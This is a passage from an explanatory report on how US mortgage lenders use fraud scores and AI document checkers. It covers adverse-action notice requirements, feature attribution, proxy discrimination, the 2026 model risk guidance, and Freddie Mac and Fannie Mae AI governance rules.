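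Even an applicant who won on this question could get only the records behind a fraud score, not the score itself, because the FCRA does not require agencies to disclose "risk scores or predictors". The records are usually more important because they can show the applicant something to dispute, such as a tag from another lender marking them as a suspected fraudster, which a score alone would not.

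### The secrecy of suspicious activity reports

Banks and mortgage companies must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury Department when they suspect a crime involving at least $5,000. A forged pay stub in a mortgage application qualifies. Federal law forbids the lender to reveal the report, or any information that would show it exists, to the person it concerns, and violations can be criminal.

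A lender that has filed a suspicious activity report can still explain the denial to the applicant. The regulations let it disclose the facts and documents behind the report, as long as no one reveals the report itself or that the lender filed one.

The report is also never the reason for the denial. If an underwriter concludes that a pay stub is forged, the lender denies the loan because of the stub, and the applicant's notice is the same whether or not the fraud department files a report two weeks later. Regulation B excuses a lender from sending a notice when the law prohibits the loan, but that exception does not apply because filing a report does not prohibit the lender from making the loan.

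A lender can check its letter by asking whether it would have written the same thing if it had filed no report. It could write "We could not confirm that the pay stub dated June 14 is genuine" in either case. It would not write "We have referred this matter to the authorities" unless it had filed one. "Federal law prevents us from explaining our decision" also suggests a report, because few other laws would prevent an explanation. Staff who answer the phone need the same instructions, since an applicant may ask directly whether the lender has reported them. The safest policy is to refuse to discuss the subject with anyone, even people the lender has not reported.

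This secrecy disadvantages honest applicants. An applicant who proves that a pay stub was genuine may get the loan, but will not find out whether a report describing it as a forgery is still in a government database. Even if the lender files a correction, the applicant cannot confirm it.

### Turning a score into reasons

If a lender denies a loan because of a fraud score, it has to work out which inputs were responsible. For a simple scorecard, where each input adds a fixed number of points, it can compare the applicant's points on each input with an average. Under the CFPB's comments on credit scores, the lender can use either the average for all applicants or the average for those who only just passed, and the two can lead to different reasons for the denial.

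In this invented example, a higher fraud score is worse, so the lender looks for the inputs on which the applicant is furthest above average.

| Input | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income high for the occupation | 200 | 190 | 40 |
| Address missing from credit file | 150 | 60 | 30 |
| Unusual pay stub layout | 120 | 100 | 10 |

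Compared with people who just passed, the applicant stands out most for the missing address, at 90 points above that group's average. Compared with everyone, the applicant stands out most for income, at 160 points above average. A lender could honestly give either reason, but the first would lead the applicant to contact the credit bureau and the second their employer.

Machine learning models rarely give each input a fixed number of points, because the effect of one input depends on the others. Lenders therefore use feature attribution, which divides a score among the inputs. The best-known method, SHAP, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score.

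Suppose a typical applicant scores 300. An unusual pay stub layout alone would raise the score to 400, and a missing address alone would raise it to 350, but the two together raise it to 950, above the lender's threshold of 900. If the layout is counted first, it adds 100 points and the address adds 550. If the address is counted first, it adds 50 and the layout adds 600. Averaged over the two orders, the layout adds 350 points and the address adds 300, which together make up the full increase of 650.

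These numbers divide responsibility for the score fairly but can mislead the applicant about what to fix. Correcting the address alone would bring the score down to 400, but an applicant given two reasons of nearly equal weight may think both need fixing. To learn what one correction would do, the lender has to rerun the model with only that input changed, which is easy but is not part of SHAP.

Attribution can also hide a proxy. Suppose a model like the one in the Glendale example assigns 60 points each to an applicant's bank, employer and neighborhood, all of which partly indicate Armenian ancestry. Four other inputs contribute between 70 and 110 points each. The CFPB suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, so a lender that lists the top four would leave out all three proxies, although their combined 180 points exceed the contribution of any input on the list. Grouping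 related inputs before ranking them would avoid this. The applicant would then see something like "bank, employer and location", which could alert a lawyer to possible discrimination.

Even a perfect attribution explains only the model's output. It does not show that the input was correct, or that an underwriter who later read the file denied the loan for the same reason. If the underwriter made the decision, the lender should ask the underwriter for the reasons behind it.

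### A genuine pay stub and four possible notices

Linh Nguyễn, a hypothetical dental assistant at a practice with five employees, applies for a mortgage and sends a genuine pay stub. The payroll program printed the "ễ" in a substitute font, so the lender's document checker marks the stub as altered. The underwriter phones the practice on a Friday afternoon, when it is closed, and denies the loan.

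| Reason in the notice | Does it satisfy Regulation B? | What Nguyễn would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| "Application did not meet our verification standards" | No, because it only cites internal standards | Ask the lender what this means, or give up |
| "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" | No, because it is false | Look for a cheaper home or a co-borrower |
| "Unable to verify income" | Doubtful | Send the next pay stub, which has the same font |
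| "We believe the pay stub dated June 14 was altered, and we could not reach the employer to confirm your income" | Yes | Get the practice or its payroll company to confirm the stub |

The false notice does the most damage because Nguyễn will act on it. Choosing a cheaper home won't clear the fraud flag, and the same pay stub could get the next application denied too. Citibank's invented reasons misled applicants in the same way.

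A lender is most likely to send the third notice, and there is a case for it. It is on the CFPB's own form, and the underwriter did try and fail to verify the income. But the underwriter's main reason was the belief that the stub was forged. Without that belief, the underwriter would probably have called again on Monday after the first call went unanswered. Since the reasons must accurately describe what the lender considered, the notice should mention the stub. The 2023 circular would have made this argument easier to win.

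With the fourth notice, Nguyễn can collect the right evidence, such as a letter from the payroll company, a bank statement showing matching deposits or a tax transcript. If a vendor's consumer report contributed, the lender must also name the vendor in the notice, so Nguyễn can dispute the finding with the vendor and perhaps prevent the same flag at other lenders. Notices this specific would also help a housing counselor notice a pattern among Vietnamese clients.

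The law does not require the lender to reconsider or to say what evidence would change its decision. A good lender would do both, preferably before denying the loan. Some states may give applicants more rights. Colorado has adopted rules on when a company can refuse a consumer's request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A human review would help Nguyễn only if the reviewer phoned the practice instead of rereading the same fraud finding.

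### Whether detailed reasons teach forgers

Lenders and vendors reasonably worry that precise reasons will help criminals improve their forgeries. Someone who learns that a detector flagged the font in the net pay box will fix the font next time. An organized group can send in many applications and compare the letters it receives, and AI has made each new attempt easy.

Many of the people who receive these notices have probably committed fraud. In the earlier example, a tool flagged 80 fraudulent applications and 495 honest ones. If underwriters cleared 475 of the honest ones and denied the rest, the denial letters would go to 80 fraudsters and 20 honest applicants. A vendor could fairly object to writing helpful letters to a group in which 80% committed fraud.

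Naming the suspect document in a denial letter helps honest applicants much more than it helps forgers. A forger already knows which document is fake, so learning that the lender doubts the June 14 pay stub reveals little beyond the fact that the forgery failed, which the denial itself suggests. For an honest applicant, it is the most important fact in the letter, and one they could not have guessed. Describing the font that raised suspicion, however, would show a forger what to fix, while an honest applicant can usually prove their income without knowing about it.

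Regulation B requires a lender to disclose the factors behind a denial but not how or why they counted against the applicant. The risk of helping forgers is a good reason to keep the detector's methods secret, but it doesn't justify writing "unable to verify income" when the lender believes a document is fake.

Identity theft calls for more care, because the notice may go to an address the thief chose. A lender that writes "your address does not match 14 Elm Street" would then give the thief the victim's real address. The lender could instead write "We could not confirm your identity from your address history", which is specific enough for an honest applicant to act on.

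Lenders could avoid much of the conflict by basing denials on checks that still work when forgers know about them. If a lender reveals that a payroll company's records show a salary of $3,000 and not $5,000, a forger cannot change those records, but an honest applicant can use the information to find a payroll error. If the lender treats the document checker's result as a reason to seek such records, and denies the loan only on what they show, it can explain its decision in full without mentioning the checker's methods.

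## Rules for managing fraud models at banks and mortgage companies

A lender can give accurate reasons for a denial only if it knows what its fraud tool measures and how often the tool is wrong. In model risk management, banks test a model before using it, compare its predictions with what happened, and give someone the power to change it or switch it off. The federal banking agencies issued model risk management guidance in 2011 and replaced it on April 17, 2026.

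The guidance does not cover nonbank mortgage companies, which make more than half of US home-purchase loans. But most of them sell loans to Freddie Mac or Fannie Mae, whose AI rules took effect in 2026.

### What the guidance asks of a fraud score

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance. The Federal Reserve published it as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It applies to many kinds of models and does not discuss fraud, but a large bank could follow it for a fraud score that it buys to screen mortgage applications.

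The bank's reviewers would begin with the design, asking what the vendor counted as fraud. If that included early payment default, they should object that the score partly measures whether borrowers have savings. The guidance acknowledges that the vendor may refuse to show its code or training data, but says sound practice still includes understanding the vendor's data and testing whether the score is accurate for the bank's own purposes.

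The reviewers would also look at how the bank uses the score, because even a sound model is risky if misused. A vendor may sell a score for choosing which files to read. A bank that rejects everyone who scores over 900 is using the score for something the vendor may never have tested.

The bank should monitor the score after launch. Suppose a payroll company redesigns its pay stubs in January, and the share of its stubs that trigger an alert rises from 2% to 9%. The redesign, rather than a rise in forgery, probably caused the increase, so the bank should suspend the alert for those stubs until the vendor updates it.

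Under the guidance, banks should also consider how their models interact. An identity check and a fraud score may rely on the same address history. If that history is out of date, the applicant gets two flags, and an underwriter may mistake them for independent evidence.

Finally, the guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who have the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. An analyst who spots the problem with early payment default but cannot delay the launch does not provide effective challenge.

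The bank decides how much of this work a model needs based on the model's purpose and its effect on the business. If the bank judges a fraud score "immaterial", it may only need to list the score and monitor it. A bank could argue that a score is immaterial because an underwriter makes the final decision, though a score that screens every application would be hard to call immaterial.

The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and the context makes clear that these are mainly the bank's. The 2011 version covered adverse consequences in general, including damage to a bank's reputation. The narrower definition matters for fraud models because wrongly flagging an honest borrower costs a bank little compared with missing a fraud. If a bank earns $4,000 on a typical loan and loses $45,000 on a forced repurchase, as assumed earlier, driving away 11 honest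 borrowers costs it about as much as missing one fraud.

### Comparing flags with outcomes

Outcomes analysis means checking a model's predictions against what happened. This is fairly easy for a credit score, because after two years the bank knows which borrowers stopped paying, but it is harder for a fraud score because the bank often never finds out which applicants lied.

The invented lender from an earlier section flagged 575 of its 10,000 applications, 80 of them fraudulent and 495 honest. The lender does not have those last two numbers. Its records might look like this:

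| What happened to the flagged application | Number | Really fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer cleared the flag | 430 | 0 |
| Reviewer found proof of fraud | 30 | 30 |
| Denied without proof, or applicant withdrew | 115 | 50 |

From the first two columns, the lender can tell only that the tool's precision is between 5% (if all 115 unresolved applicants were honest) and 25% (if all were lying). The true figure is 14%. If the lender counts every unresolved case as fraud, as DWP did when it treated each declined request as a correct flag, it will think the tool is almost twice as precise as it is. It could estimate the precision much more accurately by investigating 40 of the 115 files, picked at random.

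Missed fraud is harder to measure. Among the 9,425 applications that the tool did not flag, 20 are fraudulent. If the lender checked 500 of them at random, it would expect to find one fraud and would have about a one in three chance of finding none. To expect to find ten, it would have to check about 4,700, which few lenders would pay for. A lender can test a document checker more cheaply by running it on a few hundred pay stubs, some genuine and some that staff have altered. This works less well for a fraud score, because staff would have to guess how real fraudsters fill in an application.

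The guidance doesn't call for banks to break any of these results down by race, ethnicity or age. A mortgage lender that has already counted its cleared flags could do so with very little extra work, since it holds the applicants' data. But a bank could follow the guidance by reporting only its overall precision, and never learn that it had cleared twice as many flags on Asian applicants.

### What changed in April 2026

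Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compares the old and new versions. These are the changes that matter most for fraud tools:

| | Earlier guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to banks with assets of | $1 billion or more | Over $30 billion |
| Definition of a model | Includes methods based on mathematical theories | Only "complex" methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories |
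| Fixed rules | No explicit exclusion | Excluded if no such theory underlies them |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Rigor matters more than organizational structure |
| Staff overruling the model | Detailed discussion | No detailed discussion |

It is a pity that the discussion of overrides was lost, because the alerts that underwriters clear are the best evidence most lenders have about a fraud tool. If underwriters clear 90% of the alerts about cheaper homes, the bank should probably change or drop those alerts.

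The change that drew the most attention is the guidance's statement that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, the agencies keep their power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. A bank whose fraud model violated the Fair Housing Act could therefore still face enforcement action, but for the violation rather than for failing to test the model.

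The guidance does not mention discrimination. The agencies also withdrew several older documents, listed in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), including a 1997 OCC bulletin on credit scoring with an appendix on compliance as well as safety.

There is a reasonable case for the new approach. Orrick notes complaints that examiners had applied the old guidance more rigidly than its drafters intended, especially at community banks. A bank with 40 employees that buys one fraud score does not need an annual validation report. The new guidance also lets a bank with an urgent need use a model before finishing its validation if it compensates with limits or closer monitoring, which could help when a new kind of forgery appears. A sensible limit would be to let the model send files to reviewers but not let anyone deny a loan based on its output.

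### Generative AI and the missing request for information

The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to rely on their general risk controls for these systems. The agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future", asking the public about model risk and banks' use of AI. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) still described the request as a plan in May. As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have published it.

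The OCC's own framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), dated November 4, is meant to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, which a recent executive order renamed "super intelligence". The OCC prepared the text with the help of AI. The framework covers uses including credit decisions and fraud detection, but it is meant mainly for generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers other systems.

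Under the OCC's framework, a tool's risk depends on the consequences of a mistake, not on how sophisticated the technology is. The framework gives the example of a simple rules-based program that can start payments, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By this logic, a document checker whose result can end a home purchase deserves close attention, however simple it is. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors a bank may consider, including the effect on customers, whether a decision can be reversed and how explainable the tool is.

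Nearly every suggestion in the framework is worded as something a bank "may" or "could" do. Morrison Foerster explains that the framework creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks. According to the framework, AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, but its opacity can make violations harder to detect.

Examiners can still ask about AI. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) described the suggested questions and risk tiers that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received in September. The playbook is for bank examiners, but state agencies usually license mortgage companies too and could use parts of it for them.

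### Freddie Mac's and Fannie Mae's rules

Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae can set rules for any lender that wants to sell them loans, whether or not it is a bank.

Freddie Mac's AI governance rules took effect on March 3, 2026. According to National Mortgage News' *Freddie Mac issues updates mandating AI governance*, lenders must show that they have effective procedures for "the mapping, measuring and managing of AI risks". They must monitor their AI tools for threats to data integrity, audit them for weaknesses, and separate duties so that nobody has a conflict of interest. The lender is responsible even when a vendor built the tool.

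Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) requires lenders to have written policies with a named owner, who must review them at least once a year. Lenders must also hold their vendors to standards no less protective. The rules took effect on August 6, 120 days after Fannie Mae published them.

Neither set of rules appears to require a test for discrimination. Fannie Mae's letter never uses the word, though it does require lenders to comply with "applicable laws", which include ECOA and the Fair Housing Act. Both companies also require AI to be "trustworthy". Freddie Mac's phrase about mapping, measuring and managing comes almost word for word from a voluntary AI framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. That framework lists fairness "with harmful bias managed" among the characteristics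 of trustworthy AI. A lender using NIST's definition would therefore test for bias, but one that took "trustworthy" to mean "reliable and secure" could skip the test and still say it had followed the rules.

The two companies are also badly placed to notice wrong flags, since Fannie Mae's quality reviews cover only loans it has bought.

### Three tools at two lenders

How the rules apply depends on the tool and the lender, but the discrimination laws apply in every case. In the table, "large bank" means a national bank with more than $30 billion in assets.

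| Tool | Large bank | Non-bank lender |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning fraud score | April 2026 guidance, plus Freddie Mac's and Fannie Mae's rules on loans it sells them | Freddie Mac's and Fannie Mae's rules |
| Fixed rule, such as flagging anyone who buys a home worth less than half their last one | Probably none of these | Probably none of these |
| Generative AI document checker | OCC examiner framework, plus Freddie Mac's and Fannie Mae's rules on loans it sells them | Freddie Mac's and Fannie Mae's rules |

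The fraud score gets the most attention. A large bank has detailed guidance on good practice, though nobody will criticize it for falling short. A non-bank lender must have policies, an owner and vendor controls, but it could probably satisfy Fannie Mae's letter without calculating how many of its fraud flags were wrong, because the letter lets the lender decide how to measure risk.

The fixed rule could flag the retired teacher moving to Florida, but it is mostly outside these requirements. The April guidance excludes it unless it is based on a statistical or financial theory. A bank might therefore have to include the rule if its analysts chose "half" by studying past frauds, but not if its fraud manager picked the number. This is backwards, because the manager's guess needs testing more. Orrick suggests that banks review their lists of models, since the new definition may exclude simple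 rule-based systems. Freddie Mac's and Fannie Mae's rules cover AI and machine learning, and a fixed rule is neither by any ordinary definition.

**The generative AI checker** is the riskiest of the three if nobody tests it. In the earlier receipt experiment, general-purpose models differed greatly in how often they wrongly flagged genuine receipts. The April guidance directs banks to test vendors' products, but it doesn't apply to this checker. A large bank supervised by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC does not have the OCC's framework either.

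A vendor's software update can also take a tool outside the April guidance without the lender doing anything. The guidance covers a neural network that looks for altered pixels, but not a generative model that reads the same pay stub, so it would no longer cover a tool that switched from the first to the second. In National Mortgage Professional's *August 6 Isn't The Finish Line* (2026), Brian Vieaux, president of the mortgage standards body MISMO, writes that vendors keep adding AI through routine updates, including to fraud detection platforms, and that some lenders use AI without realizing it. A lender should therefore require the vendor by contract to announce any such change of model, and should rerun its tests on genuine documents when one happens.

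### Which models get tested for bias

The rules on model risk leave bias testing to a lender's fair lending staff. The interview study by Black and colleagues found that firms usually give each model a risk rating to decide how closely to test it. One interviewee said that "the closer the model is to the consumer, the higher the fair lending risk". Models used to decide who gets a loan or at what price receive the deepest review, including a full disparate impact analysis, while other models get a lighter review.

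The study does not discuss fraud models, so it is unclear how often firms test them. Its account of the ratings suggests that a firm could rate a fraud score low because it only sends files to an underwriter, or high because it directly affects the applicant, who may face three weeks of questions or lose the house. The high rating is more sensible, though it costs the firm more.

A firm that tests its fraud model may use the wrong test. Interviewees said that most firms begin by checking whether each input is "intuitively related to credit worthiness", and that some firms sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists. A recently issued Social Security number does not indicate whether someone will repay a loan, so it should fail this check. But it is a warning sign of an invented borrower, so a fraud team would want an exception. Once the firm grants exceptions for anything that might indicate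 fraud, the review no longer keeps out many proxies for protected characteristics.

Interviewees said model risk staff, who mostly want accuracy, have to "hash it out" with fair lending staff, who may accept a small loss of accuracy to narrow a gap between groups. The business side makes the final decision, and an executive may reject a fairer model as too expensive and accept the legal risk.

Interviewees said they did this work mainly because of examinations by regulators and worried less about lawsuits. "We go through fair lending exams all the time", one lawyer explained. Another interviewee said that insurance companies, which did not regularly test for bias, would not do so unless they had to. A lawyer also pointed out that testing when the law doesn't require it can add to a firm's risk, presumably because the results could become evidence against it.

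That incentive has weakened since the interviews. In July 2025, the OCC told its examiners to stop examining for disparate impact and began removing the subject from its manuals (OCC, 2025; Alix, 2025). *AI, Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance* (Alix, 2025) reports that the FDIC announced in August that it would look only for disparate treatment. The CFPB, which can examine non-bank mortgage lenders, has also stopped examining for disparate impact, and its 2026 rule removed it from Regulation B. If the interviewees are right about what motivates firms, some will now test less, and testing of fraud models that were never a priority would be easy to cut.

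None of the study's 35 participants came from a smaller institution or a state regulator, and people who work in compliance may describe their employers' practices generously. Non-bank mortgage lenders may do less than the firms the study describes. Credit score vendors are entirely outside the examination system, and most fraud vendors presumably are too.

### Whether existing law is enough

Vieaux argues that lenders should not wait for new AI laws. He cites a Mortgage Bankers Association paper that concluded that existing laws, including ECOA, the Fair Housing Act and the FCRA, already govern AI in mortgage lending. MISMO belongs to the association and was about to launch certificates in AI governance, so it could gain from rules that lenders implement themselves, but these laws do apply to AI in mortgage lending.

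The fixed rule about cheaper homes supports the industry's view. AI rules have to define AI, and any definition leaves something out. The Fair Housing Act applies to a lender's practices whether they involve a neural network, a spreadsheet or an employee's judgment, so a lender can't avoid it by reclassifying a tool.

Critics reply that a law does little if nobody checks whether lenders follow it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the April guidance leaves bankers to resolve many concerns about AI themselves. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee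 urged regulators to drop their new limits on criticizing banks, mainly because of the cyber risks of AI.

The critics have the better argument about fraud flags. Private lawsuits will catch few biased tools, because applicants rarely learn that they were flagged. Examiners could see all the flags at once, but federal examiners have stopped looking for this kind of discrimination. New AI rules would not necessarily help, since the April guidance and the two companies' rules cover AI or models but barely address bias.

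One remedy that needs no new law is for Fannie Mae to ask its largest lenders how many fraud flags they raised and how many they later cleared, by race, ethnicity and age. Its letter lets it ask a lender about the safeguards on the lender's AI and for "such other information as Fannie Mae may require". There is no public sign that it has asked for these counts.
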